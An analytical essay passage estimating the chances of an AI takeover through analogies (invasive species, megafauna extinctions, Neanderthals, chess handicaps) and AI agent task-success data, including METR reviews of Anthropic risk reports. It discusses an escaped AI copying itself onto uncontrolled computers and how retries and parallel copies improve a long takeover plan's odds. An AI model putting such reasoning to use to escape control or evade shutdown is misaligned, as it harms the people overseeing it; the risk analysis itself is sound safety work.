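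People also don't choose at random which species to introduce. Jeschke and Strayer found that only about 5 percent of native vertebrates had made the crossing in either direction. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) found in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* that people are far more likely to introduce mammals that breed quickly and for many years, and that such mammals are also better at establishing themselves. Careful selection can greatly raise the success rate. According to the US National Academies, about 10 percent of introduced insects establish themselves, compared with 33 percent of those that experts choose and release to control pests. An AI that escaped from its developers would be more like the insects chosen by experts than like introduced insects in general, because its developers would have built it to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

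The success rate also depends on whether one counts species or attempts. People released European starlings in the United States several times without lasting success before the birds spread from New York's Central Park in the 1890s. Counted by species, that is one success out of one, but counting each release would include the earlier failures and give a much lower rate.

*Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2006) notes that the strongest known predictor of invasion success is how many animals people release. A small group can die out because of one hard winter, or because its members can't find mates. Some small groups do succeed, though. In 1905, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. Software doesn't need a mate and can copy itself in minutes, so an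 escaped AI might not stay vulnerable for long if it could find enough computers.

A species such as the muskrat can establish itself in Europe without taking over the continent. The closest parallel to establishment is an AI that copies itself onto computers its developers don't control and keeps running there. The high rates for vertebrates suggest that uninvited newcomers can often persist, but don't measure how often they come to dominate everything else.

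### Whether larger brains help

Introducing species to new places unintentionally tests whether intelligence helps them establish themselves. If cleverness helps animals cope with unfamiliar food and predators, species with bigger brains should succeed more often. Large animals have large brains because their bodies are large, so biologists usually measure relative brain size, which is how much bigger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its weight.

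In 2005, Daniel Sol and others reported that birds with relatively large brains had done better across more than 600 introductions. The birds' tendency to invent new ways of feeding seemed to explain the advantage. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) used brain measurements for 66 introduced mammal species. It left out introductions less than 20 years old, since it was too early to tell whether they would last. Of 446 introductions, 343 (77 percent) succeeded.

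Relative brain size made a difference to the odds of success, but absolute brain size did not. The estimated effect of relative brain size was 1.45, with a standard error of 0.64 (p = 0.029). This is the increase in the natural logarithm of the odds when the logarithm of relative brain size rises by one. Sol and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used for brain size. If it was the natural one, doubling a species' brain size without changing its body size multiplies the odds by 2^1.45, or about 2.7, which would raise a mammal's chance of success from the average 77 percent to about 90 percent. If it was base 10, the multiplier is about 1.5, and the chance would rise to about 84 percent.

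The estimate is imprecise, and even with natural logarithms the data are consistent with a multiplier anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7. But the effect held up in several checks. When the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species can use, it rose to 1.94, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3.8 or 1.8, depending on the logarithm used.

Amiel, Tingley and Shine repeated the test in *Smart Moves* (2011) on 561 introductions of 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often in six of the world's seven major biological regions. In three of those six, the effect could easily have been zero, partly because two of the three had only one or two recorded failures. In the seventh region, Australasia, species with smaller brains for their body size did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food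 there may be too scarce to support a large brain, which uses a lot of energy.

They also doubt that intelligence explains the whole pattern. Amphibians and reptiles have small forebrains, the part of the brain that biologists usually credit for flexible behaviour in birds and mammals. A bigger brain may help a frog or lizard mainly by improving its senses or control of movement. If so, the brain studies are less relevant to an AI, whose advantage would be in planning and reasoning.

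Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it:

- John Drake's study of 39 introduced fish species found no benefit from larger brains, as Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young did better than fish that abandon their eggs, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*.
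- Among parrots in the mainland United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) found no sign that brain size mattered (p = 0.341). The species that had arrived earliest were the likeliest to be breeding. The test was a simple one, and it left out how many birds had escaped and how fast they reproduce.
- Birds have also reached remote islands without human help. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018) compared 121 families and found that those with larger brains were no likelier to have colonised such islands. Pigeons and rails got there as well as crows and parrots. Island birds do have relatively large brains, but they seem to have evolved them after arriving.

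The parrot result is only weak evidence against Sol's, because all parrots have large brains for their size, which makes any benefit hard to detect. The fish result is a better reason to doubt that the effect holds for all vertebrates. Large brains are also only one way to cope with difficult surroundings. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) notes that grouse, for example, have small brains but live all year in places with harsh and changeable weather.

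A relatively larger brain probably helps birds and mammals settle in a new place, but the benefit is modest and other advantages can substitute for it. None of these studies compares species as far apart as humans and deer. Only humans have had an advantage that large, so we have to look at them to see what it can do.

### Large mammals after humans arrived

Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the world's large land mammals disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized marsupials. Palaeontologists often count the losses by genus, a group of closely related species. Among mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms, Australia lost about 88 percent of its genera, South America 83 percent and North America 72 percent. Eurasia lost about a third, and Africa about a fifth.

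This order fits the idea that humans were responsible. Africa's animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for more than two million years, so they had time to adapt as human hunting slowly improved. The first humans that Australian and American animals met were already skilled hunters. The clearest case is New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and within about 150 years wiped out all nine species of moa, large flightless birds. The climate changed far too little in that time to explain the extinctions.

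The settlers didn't need to want the moa gone, and on the continents the hunting need not even have been intense. Suppose that a population of large animals can grow by at most 5 percent a year and people kill 7 percent of it every year. It then shrinks by about 2 percent a year, which a hunter would hardly notice. After t years, a population that began with one million animals has

1,000,000 × 0.98^t

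left. That falls to 100 animals after about 450 years, which is a very short time by the standards of the fossil record. The same hunting would do nothing to rats, which can replace such losses within weeks. This may be why large mammals, which breed slowly, suffered far more than small ones.

Some researchers put at least part of the blame on the climate. In North America, many of the extinctions happened between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age was ending and temperatures swung sharply. Archaeologists have found few sites with clear evidence that people killed these animals. Human footprints in New Mexico seem to be more than 20,000 years old, so people may have lived alongside mammoths for thousands of years before the mammoths died out. In Australia, the dates of both human arrival and the extinctions are too uncertain to show how closely one followed the other.

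The main problem with the climate explanation is that the same animals had survived many earlier ice ages and warm periods. A changing climate may still have reduced their numbers and left them unable to withstand hunting. The evidence now favours a large human role overall, though its size probably differed between continents.

The 88 percent is a share of genera, so even if humans caused all of these losses, it isn't the chance that an AI would defeat humanity. The continents are also not independent trials. The same species arrived on each of them, so together they give only one example of what happens when a far more intelligent species appears.

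### Neanderthals and other humans

Other human species are a closer comparison than mammoths because they competed with our ancestors for the same food and shelter. Several human species were alive around 100,000 years ago, but by about 40,000 years ago ours was probably the only one left, or close to it.

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Their brains were as large as ours and they made complex tools, but they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Modern humans may have taken the best hunting grounds, had larger social networks to fall back on in bad years, or brought new diseases. But Neanderthals were already few and scattered, and genetic evidence shows that some groups were badly inbred. A population like that could have died out from bad luck or a series of cold spells, even without competition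 from modern humans.

The newcomers did not win every time, either. DNA from some of the first modern humans in Europe, who lived around 45,000 years ago, shows that their groups left no living descendants. Someone comparing the two species then might have expected Neanderthals to outlast modern humans, since they had survived in Europe for so long.

Interbreeding makes it harder to say what happened to the Neanderthals. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from them. Different people carry different pieces, so a good part of the Neanderthal genome still exists. Some Neanderthals therefore joined modern human groups and had children. If enough did, their small population could have vanished partly by being absorbed into the larger one. That would count as extinction in the fossil record, even if nobody was killed. People in Asia and the Pacific also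 carry DNA from the Denisovans, another group of humans.

The extinction of *Homo floresiensis* is harder still to explain. These humans lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood a little over a metre tall and had brains about a third the size of ours. Their last known bones are about 60,000 years old, and the last stone tools that seem to be theirs are about 50,000 years old. Modern humans were spreading through the region around that time, but there is no direct evidence that the two met. The climate on Flores was also becoming drier, and the small elephant-like animals they hunted were declining.

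Every other human species is extinct, but we can't assume that ours displaced them all. Many earlier human species died out before *Homo sapiens* had spread widely, and changes in climate are the most likely cause for several of them. Neanderthals are the best candidate for a species that ours displaced. But the two species may have differed little in raw intelligence, and the outcome may have depended more on population size and how well groups shared knowledge.

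### Pests that people cannot get rid of

Humans have tried hard to eliminate some species and failed. A reader of the review in The Argument makes this point against Yudkowsky, who likes to cite horses as animals whose numbers humans control. The reader's counterexample is *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. Humans are far more intelligent than this mosquito and would be better off without it, yet they are nowhere near wiping it out. Rats, pigeons and poison ivy are doing well too. House mice have lived alongside people for 12,000 to 15,000 years, according to *The demographic history of house mice*, and have travelled with them to most of the world.

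These cases show that greater intelligence doesn't automatically give an actor what it wants. But people have put only modest effort into most of these fights. Governments and donors spend about $4 billion a year on malaria, well under 0.01 percent of the world's economic output. When people have committed fully, they have sometimes succeeded. An African malaria mosquito invaded north-eastern Brazil in 1930 and caused a terrible epidemic. By 1940, a campaign of house-to-house spraying and poisoning of breeding pools had removed it from the country. Conservationists have cleared rats from hundreds of islands. Vaccination ended smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle.

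People could kill many more mosquitoes by draining every wetland and spraying every field, but they hold back because they need clean water and other insects. An AI that did not depend on living things might have no such reason to hold back. Human methods are also improving. In 2018, researchers released mosquitoes with a self-spreading genetic change into caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, and the populations collapsed within about a year. Centuries of failure with traps and poisons would have been a poor guide to that result.

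Pests survive mainly because they breed fast, hide well and can live on scraps. Humans are worse at all three. They usually have one child at a time and take more than a decade to mature, much like the large mammals that died out. Most people also depend on farms, water systems and electricity that an attacker could disrupt. But there are more than eight billion people, living in almost every climate on Earth, and unlike mammoths, they can work out what is killing them and organise a response. A plan to kill every human would have to deal with survivors in remote places who knew they were being hunted.

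A takeover would not require killing everyone, though. Mosquitoes have survived human efforts to kill them, but they have no say over what humans do. If people survived an AI takeover in the same way, they would still have lost control of their future.

### Control without extinction

The human record looks much worse for other species when measured by control rather than extinction. Wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of the world's mammals by weight, and humans and their livestock make up the rest. Farming takes up nearly half of the land where plants can readily grow. The survival of gorillas, tigers and whales depends largely on what people decide. Most of these species still exist, so a count of extinctions would miss their loss of control.

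Humans took a very long time to reach their present position. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and was fairly rare for most of that time. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the greatest changes came in the last few centuries. Human brains did not grow over that last period, so the later gains came from shared knowledge. An AI would start with most of that knowledge, so the slow rise of humans is a weak reason to expect an AI to rise slowly.

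But the AI's opponents would have the knowledge too. When people reached Australia, the animals there could not study them, switch them off, form alliances against them or learn to make spears. Conquests like those of Cortés and Pizarro are closer to an AI takeover in this respect, because both sides could plan and bargain, even though the gap in ability was much smaller.

Species don't plan their expansion. Stone Age groups were mostly looking for food, and none set out to control the world's habitats. Because there were no takeover attempts to count, the record is weaker evidence about a deliberate attempt. It also suggests that a more capable newcomer could end up in control without attempting a takeover, by pursuing its own aims and using more and more of what others need.

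Usefulness has protected some animals, but only while it lasted. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s, when farms and cities relied on their labour. By 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them, about 3 million were left. Owners had stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, even though they had nothing against them.

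## AI agents: success rates on long tasks

Coups, companies and species are imperfect comparisons partly because none of them involves an AI, so this section looks at the tasks that people give AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out jobs with many steps, such as writing, testing and debugging a program, with little human help. Agents succeed at most short tasks and fail at most very long ones, and a takeover would be a very long task.

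Today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg expects the gap to close, so the protection lasts only as long as agents keep failing at long tasks.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the usual way of measuring how well AI agents do on long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Models at the time nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a person a few minutes, but rarely at tasks that take a person more than about four hours. They seemed to have most of the skills needed for single steps but had trouble carrying out many steps in a row.

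A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers calculate it:

1. They pay skilled professionals to do each task and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have to estimate the time instead.
2. They have an agent attempt each task six times.
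3. They fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

An agent with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Its results varied from run to run on the remaining third.

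Horizons have grown quickly since then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a horizon of about 12 hours (interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

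The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours). The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

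The 40-hour figure is rough because METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. If METR's times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference in speed between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time is more reliable. It changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

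### Work that is harder to check

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. The human completion times are for people new to the project, who would take longer than regular employees. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

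The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

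Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons for ordinary work at those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, which always gives a much shorter horizon than 50 percent, Naam got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have given about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI.

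*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, some of its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

An agent's horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Some parts of a takeover, such as breaking into a computer network, resemble the tasks agents do best. Others, such as guessing whether an official would accept a bribe, are more like the tasks they do badly.

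### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at long tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This could happen if a task consists of many small steps and failing at any one of them ruins the whole task.

Suppose that an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of getting through t hours is 0.99^t, which falls to a half after 69 hours. The agent's horizon is therefore 69 hours, and its chance halves again with every further 69 hours. In general, if h is the horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

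0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which is why Ord calls h a half-life.

A plan that needs 2,000 hours of human work, or about a year for one person, would span 20 half-lives for an agent with a horizon of 100 hours. The agent's chance of success would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. With a horizon of 2,000 hours, the chance would be 50 percent, and with 20,000 hours, 93 percent.

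A plan to take over the world might well need more than 2,000 hours. But the formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so an agent would have the same chance of success on a plan ten times longer if its horizon were also ten times longer.

### What later data did to the constant rate

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

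0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On very long tasks, a person would therefore do better than an agent with the same horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another departure from the constant rate in the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the AIs. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

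A falling failure rate might mean that agents settle into a task or recover from their mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If an agent can do some tasks at almost any length and can't do others at all, most of its failures will come early, and the tasks still running will mostly be ones it can do. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that this mix explains at least part of the fall. In that case, an agent's chance of completing a plan depends less on the plan's length than on whether it includes anything the agent can't do.

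METR uses a third kind of curve. In a simple version of it, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, so the chance of success is h/(h + t). Hamilton found that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k. Ord slightly prefers the one with k because it seems more plausible in advance. For the 2,000-hour plan, the three formulas give:

| Agent's horizon | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | Odds halve as length doubles |
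|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 51 |
| 100 hours | 1 in a million | 1 in 65 | 1 in 21 |
| 2,000 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 hours | 93% | 84% | 91% |

The three formulas give similar answers for tasks close to the horizon, which are the ones researchers can test. For a plan 50 times longer than the horizon, their answers differ by a factor of about 20 trillion. A tiny estimated chance of success on a very long plan therefore comes mostly from assuming a constant failure rate, which fits the data worst of the three.

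None of them gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a good chance. But if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 20 months, and to 20,000 in about 32. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and forecasters have done badly over much shorter periods. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low and guessed more than 100. The November figure falls between the two guesses, although METR got it from a different set of tasks.

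### Freelance work and a failure rate that expired

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, in fields such as design, architecture, data analysis and software. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which co-created the test. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

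When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* described this as AI agents failing at 97 percent of real remote work, and said the robots weren't ready yet. That was accurate at the time, but by July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

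The odds of success were 1 to 39 in October 2025 and about 7 to 10 roughly 13 months later, a 27-fold increase. Some of the increase came from better software for giving the models tools and managing their work. That makes little difference here, since an AI attempting a takeover would also use the best tools it could get.

Coups have succeeded about half the time for decades, so a forecaster would get similar results using figures from 1990 or 2010. AI agents have changed so quickly that a forecaster who used the failure rate from one year earlier would have been badly wrong. Their current failure rate is therefore some evidence about a takeover attempt by a current AI, but very little evidence about an attempt several years from now.

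The index can also be used to check how well time horizons predict success on other work. The three formulas above predict that a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on an 11.5-hour task 72 to 82 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with a horizon of about 40 hours, scored about 21 percent in Anthropic's table. Many of the projects involve drawings or designs that a client has to like, which may explain much of the shortfall.

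### Recovering from mistakes

Ord's constant rate treats every failure as final. People working on a long project often make mistakes, but they usually notice them and try again. If agents can do the same, their chances on a long plan are much better than their success rates on long tasks suggest.

Suppose the 2,000-hour plan consists of 200 steps of 10 hours each, and the agent has a 100-hour horizon and a constant failure rate. It then has a 93.3 percent chance of completing each step. If every step has to work the first time, its chance of completing the plan is 0.933^200, or one in a million, the same as before.

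If the agent can retry each failed step once, the chance that a step fails both times is 0.067 × 0.067, or about 0.45 percent, and the chance of completing all 200 steps rises to about 41 percent. With two retries per step, it rises to about 94 percent, even though the agent is no more likely to succeed on each attempt.

This works only if three things are true:

- The agent can tell that a step has failed.
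- The failure does no lasting damage.
- Another try has a fresh chance of success.

The last condition often doesn't hold. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so running it again on those would have achieved nothing. A different approach or model might have helped.

Many copies of an agent can also share the work. Cotra argues that longer projects are easier to divide. A team can build different parts of a shopping website in parallel, but several people can't usefully work on one small bug at the same time. METR likewise counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of almost any size. Agents have already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into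 instructions a computer can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into separate pieces would fully work, because people on a team also rely on a shared sense of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that shared sense might itself take two months.

Dividing the work isn't enough alone, either. If 50 copies each have a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour piece and the plan needs every piece, the chance that they all succeed is again one in a quadrillion. Shorter pieces help mainly because someone can check each one and redo it if necessary.

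### What the tests leave out

Nobody tries to stop an agent from finishing a METR task or a freelance project. An AI attempting a takeover could do every step correctly and still fail because people noticed and shut it down. If an agent had a 93 percent chance of completing the work, and people had a 50 percent chance of stopping it anyway, its overall chance of success would be about 47 percent.

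Opponents also make mistakes harder to undo. If a program crashes, an agent can fix it and run it again within a few minutes. But an official who refuses a bribe may call the police, and a second offer would then probably make things worse. The calculation with retries would therefore apply to preparations that nobody else sees, but much less to steps that involve other people.

An AI would also get less practice at a takeover than at coding. As Newsroom America explains, developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. The method needs a quick and clear sign of success. Developers can quickly test whether a program works, but an AI that tried to gain a government's trust might not know for years whether it had succeeded. It could practise on simulated people, but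 real people might behave differently.

These differences all make a takeover harder than the tests suggest, while retries and shared work make it easier. Which effect is larger probably depends on the plan. Retries would help a lot if the AI could do most of its work unobserved, on computers that give clear feedback, but much less if it needed many people to cooperate at the right moment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

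In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave.

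The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

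The reviewers made a careful version of the argument from failure rates. They judged particular models at a particular date, and those models probably couldn't have carried out a catastrophic plan, whatever their goals. The same reasoning can't show that a later, more capable model would fail.

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Newsroom America reports that another, heavily redacted METR study from that month found that AI might already be doubling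 the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the limits that made the July models safe may disappear sooner than past trends suggest.

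## How much greater intelligence changes the odds

Today's AI agents fail at most very long tasks, but people who expect a takeover have a much more capable system in mind. Whether past failure rates apply to such a system depends on how much its extra ability would be worth. Odds multipliers let us compare the advantages that founders, coup leaders and introduced animals had:

| Advantage | Chance of success without it | Chance with it | Odds multiplier |
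|---|---|---|---|
| A founder's earlier success | 18–21% | 30% | 1.6–2 |
| A coup leader's place in the political elite | 29% | 76% | 8 |
| A brain twice as big for the animal's weight (mammals) | 77% | 84–90% | 1.5–2.7 |
| For comparison: going from a poor chance to a very good one | 10% | 90% | 81 |

The founder rates come from Gompers and colleagues and Lerner, and the coup rates from Albrecht and colleagues. The results for amphibians and reptiles vary more. If Amiel and colleagues used natural logarithms, doubling a species' relative brain size multiplied its odds of success by about 1.2 in the region that includes Europe and northern Asia, 1.6 in North America, 8 in Central and South America, and 0.4 in Australasia, where species with relatively bigger brains were more likely to fail.

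In the last row of the table, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes a multiplier of 81. No measured advantage is nearly that large. Two separate advantages as large as the coup leader's would almost be enough, since 8 × 8 is 64. It would take seven to ten advantages as large as the founder's.

Intelligence explains only part of these multipliers, and perhaps none of the largest one. A defence minister also has better connections than a captain and perhaps, as Sutton suggests, more force. A proven founder also has a reputation.

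### Beyond the measured range

Professional investors had agreed to back every founder in these figures, and every coup leader was a military officer. The differences in ability among these people are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence. Any estimate for an AI therefore depends on an assumption about how ability affects the odds outside the range of the data.

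Suppose a proven founder is one step above a new one in ability, and that this step multiplies the odds of success by 1.6. If every further step does the same, ten steps multiply the odds by 1.6^10, or about 110, which raises a 10 percent chance of success to 92 percent. Now suppose each step adds half as much to the logarithm of the odds as the step before. The total multiplier then stays below 1.6^2, or about 2.6, however many steps there are, and the 10 percent chance stays below about 22 percent.

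The data on founders cover only the first step, so they fit both assumptions equally well. Nobody knows how many steps separate a founder from a superintelligence.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have measured a much larger gap in skill. They use Elo ratings, on which a lead of d points gives the stronger player odds of

10^(d/400) to 1

if a draw counts as half a win. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The founder's advantage in the table is worth roughly 80 to 120 points, the coup leader's about 360, and a multiplier of 81 about 760. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, has a rating of about 2,850, and the best programs are around 3,500.

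When one player is much stronger, the two can make the game fairer by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. In an experiment with the chess program Stockfish, titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this handicap to see how much material makes up for a lack of skill. titotal has a rating of about 1,100, which gives odds of about 1 in 1.3 million in a normal game. The results against a handicapped Stockfish were:

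- Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten.
- Without its two bishops, it won about half.
- Without one rook, it won or drew about 50 games before titotal finally beat it.
- Without one knight, it won every time.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight don't matter because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win, given an extra queen.

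But Stockfish's developers did not design it to play at a disadvantage against weaker opponents. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to do this through practice games against software that imitates human players. *Queen for Knight challenge* reports that players below the level of FIDE Master, a title that requires a rating of 2,300, generally can't win a fast match against Leela even when it starts without a queen.

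Even an early version of Leela was much better than Stockfish at playing without a queen. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength with that handicap at about 1,800 on Lichess, in games of moderate length. titotal was rated 1,600 there, so the formula predicts that titotal would score about 24 percent against Leela, compared with 90 percent against Stockfish. General strength at chess hardly explains the difference, since Stockfish is one of the strongest programs there is, but Leela had learned which positions people find difficult.

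### How much a piece is worth

How much an extra piece helps a human against a chess engine depends heavily on how long the human has to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at the speed of a five-minute game or faster. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had an average rating of 2,166, and Leela performed like a player rated 2,321.

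In blitz, where players had about three minutes plus two seconds per move, Leela gave the same handicap to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 75 percent. Its performance rating was about 2,909, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games. By the rating formula, the extra time in the slow games multiplied the humans' odds by about 30.

The next table shows roughly how strong a person has to be for an even match. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs, estimated some of these figures.

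| What Leela starts without | Time for the human | Rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | Blitz | Near 2,400 |
| A queen, with the human missing a knight | Blitz (3 minutes plus 1 second per move) | About 2,600 |
| A rook | Blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move) | About 2,900 |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 2,300–2,400 |
| A knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | About 2,600 |

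If a full-strength chess program has a rating of 3,500, a rook handicap offsets a rating gap of about 1,100 points in slow games but only 600 in blitz. Under the rating formula, these gaps multiply the odds by about 560 and 30, though the formula is unreliable for gaps this large.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played the chess engine Leela at three handicaps. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match of very short games when Leela had no queen. In blitz, he lost 14–2 when it had no knight and 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. He was surprised that the larger handicap hadn't helped him more.

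Small amounts of time matter too. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up a queen for a knight and at first scored over 86 percent against strong players. The organisers then allowed one extra second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points, partly because its opponents had also practised. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a 20–14 score, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

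Winning with an extra rook still took nearly perfect play. In Jerusalem, every human winner scored at least 97 percent for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some players who scored 90 to 92 percent lost. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious mistake.

An extra piece is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes an older estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master (one title below grandmaster), about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Those advantages multiply the odds of winning by about 300, 30 and 1.3. If the same holds outside chess, humanity's armies and factories would protect it only as well as people could use them against an unfamiliar opponent.

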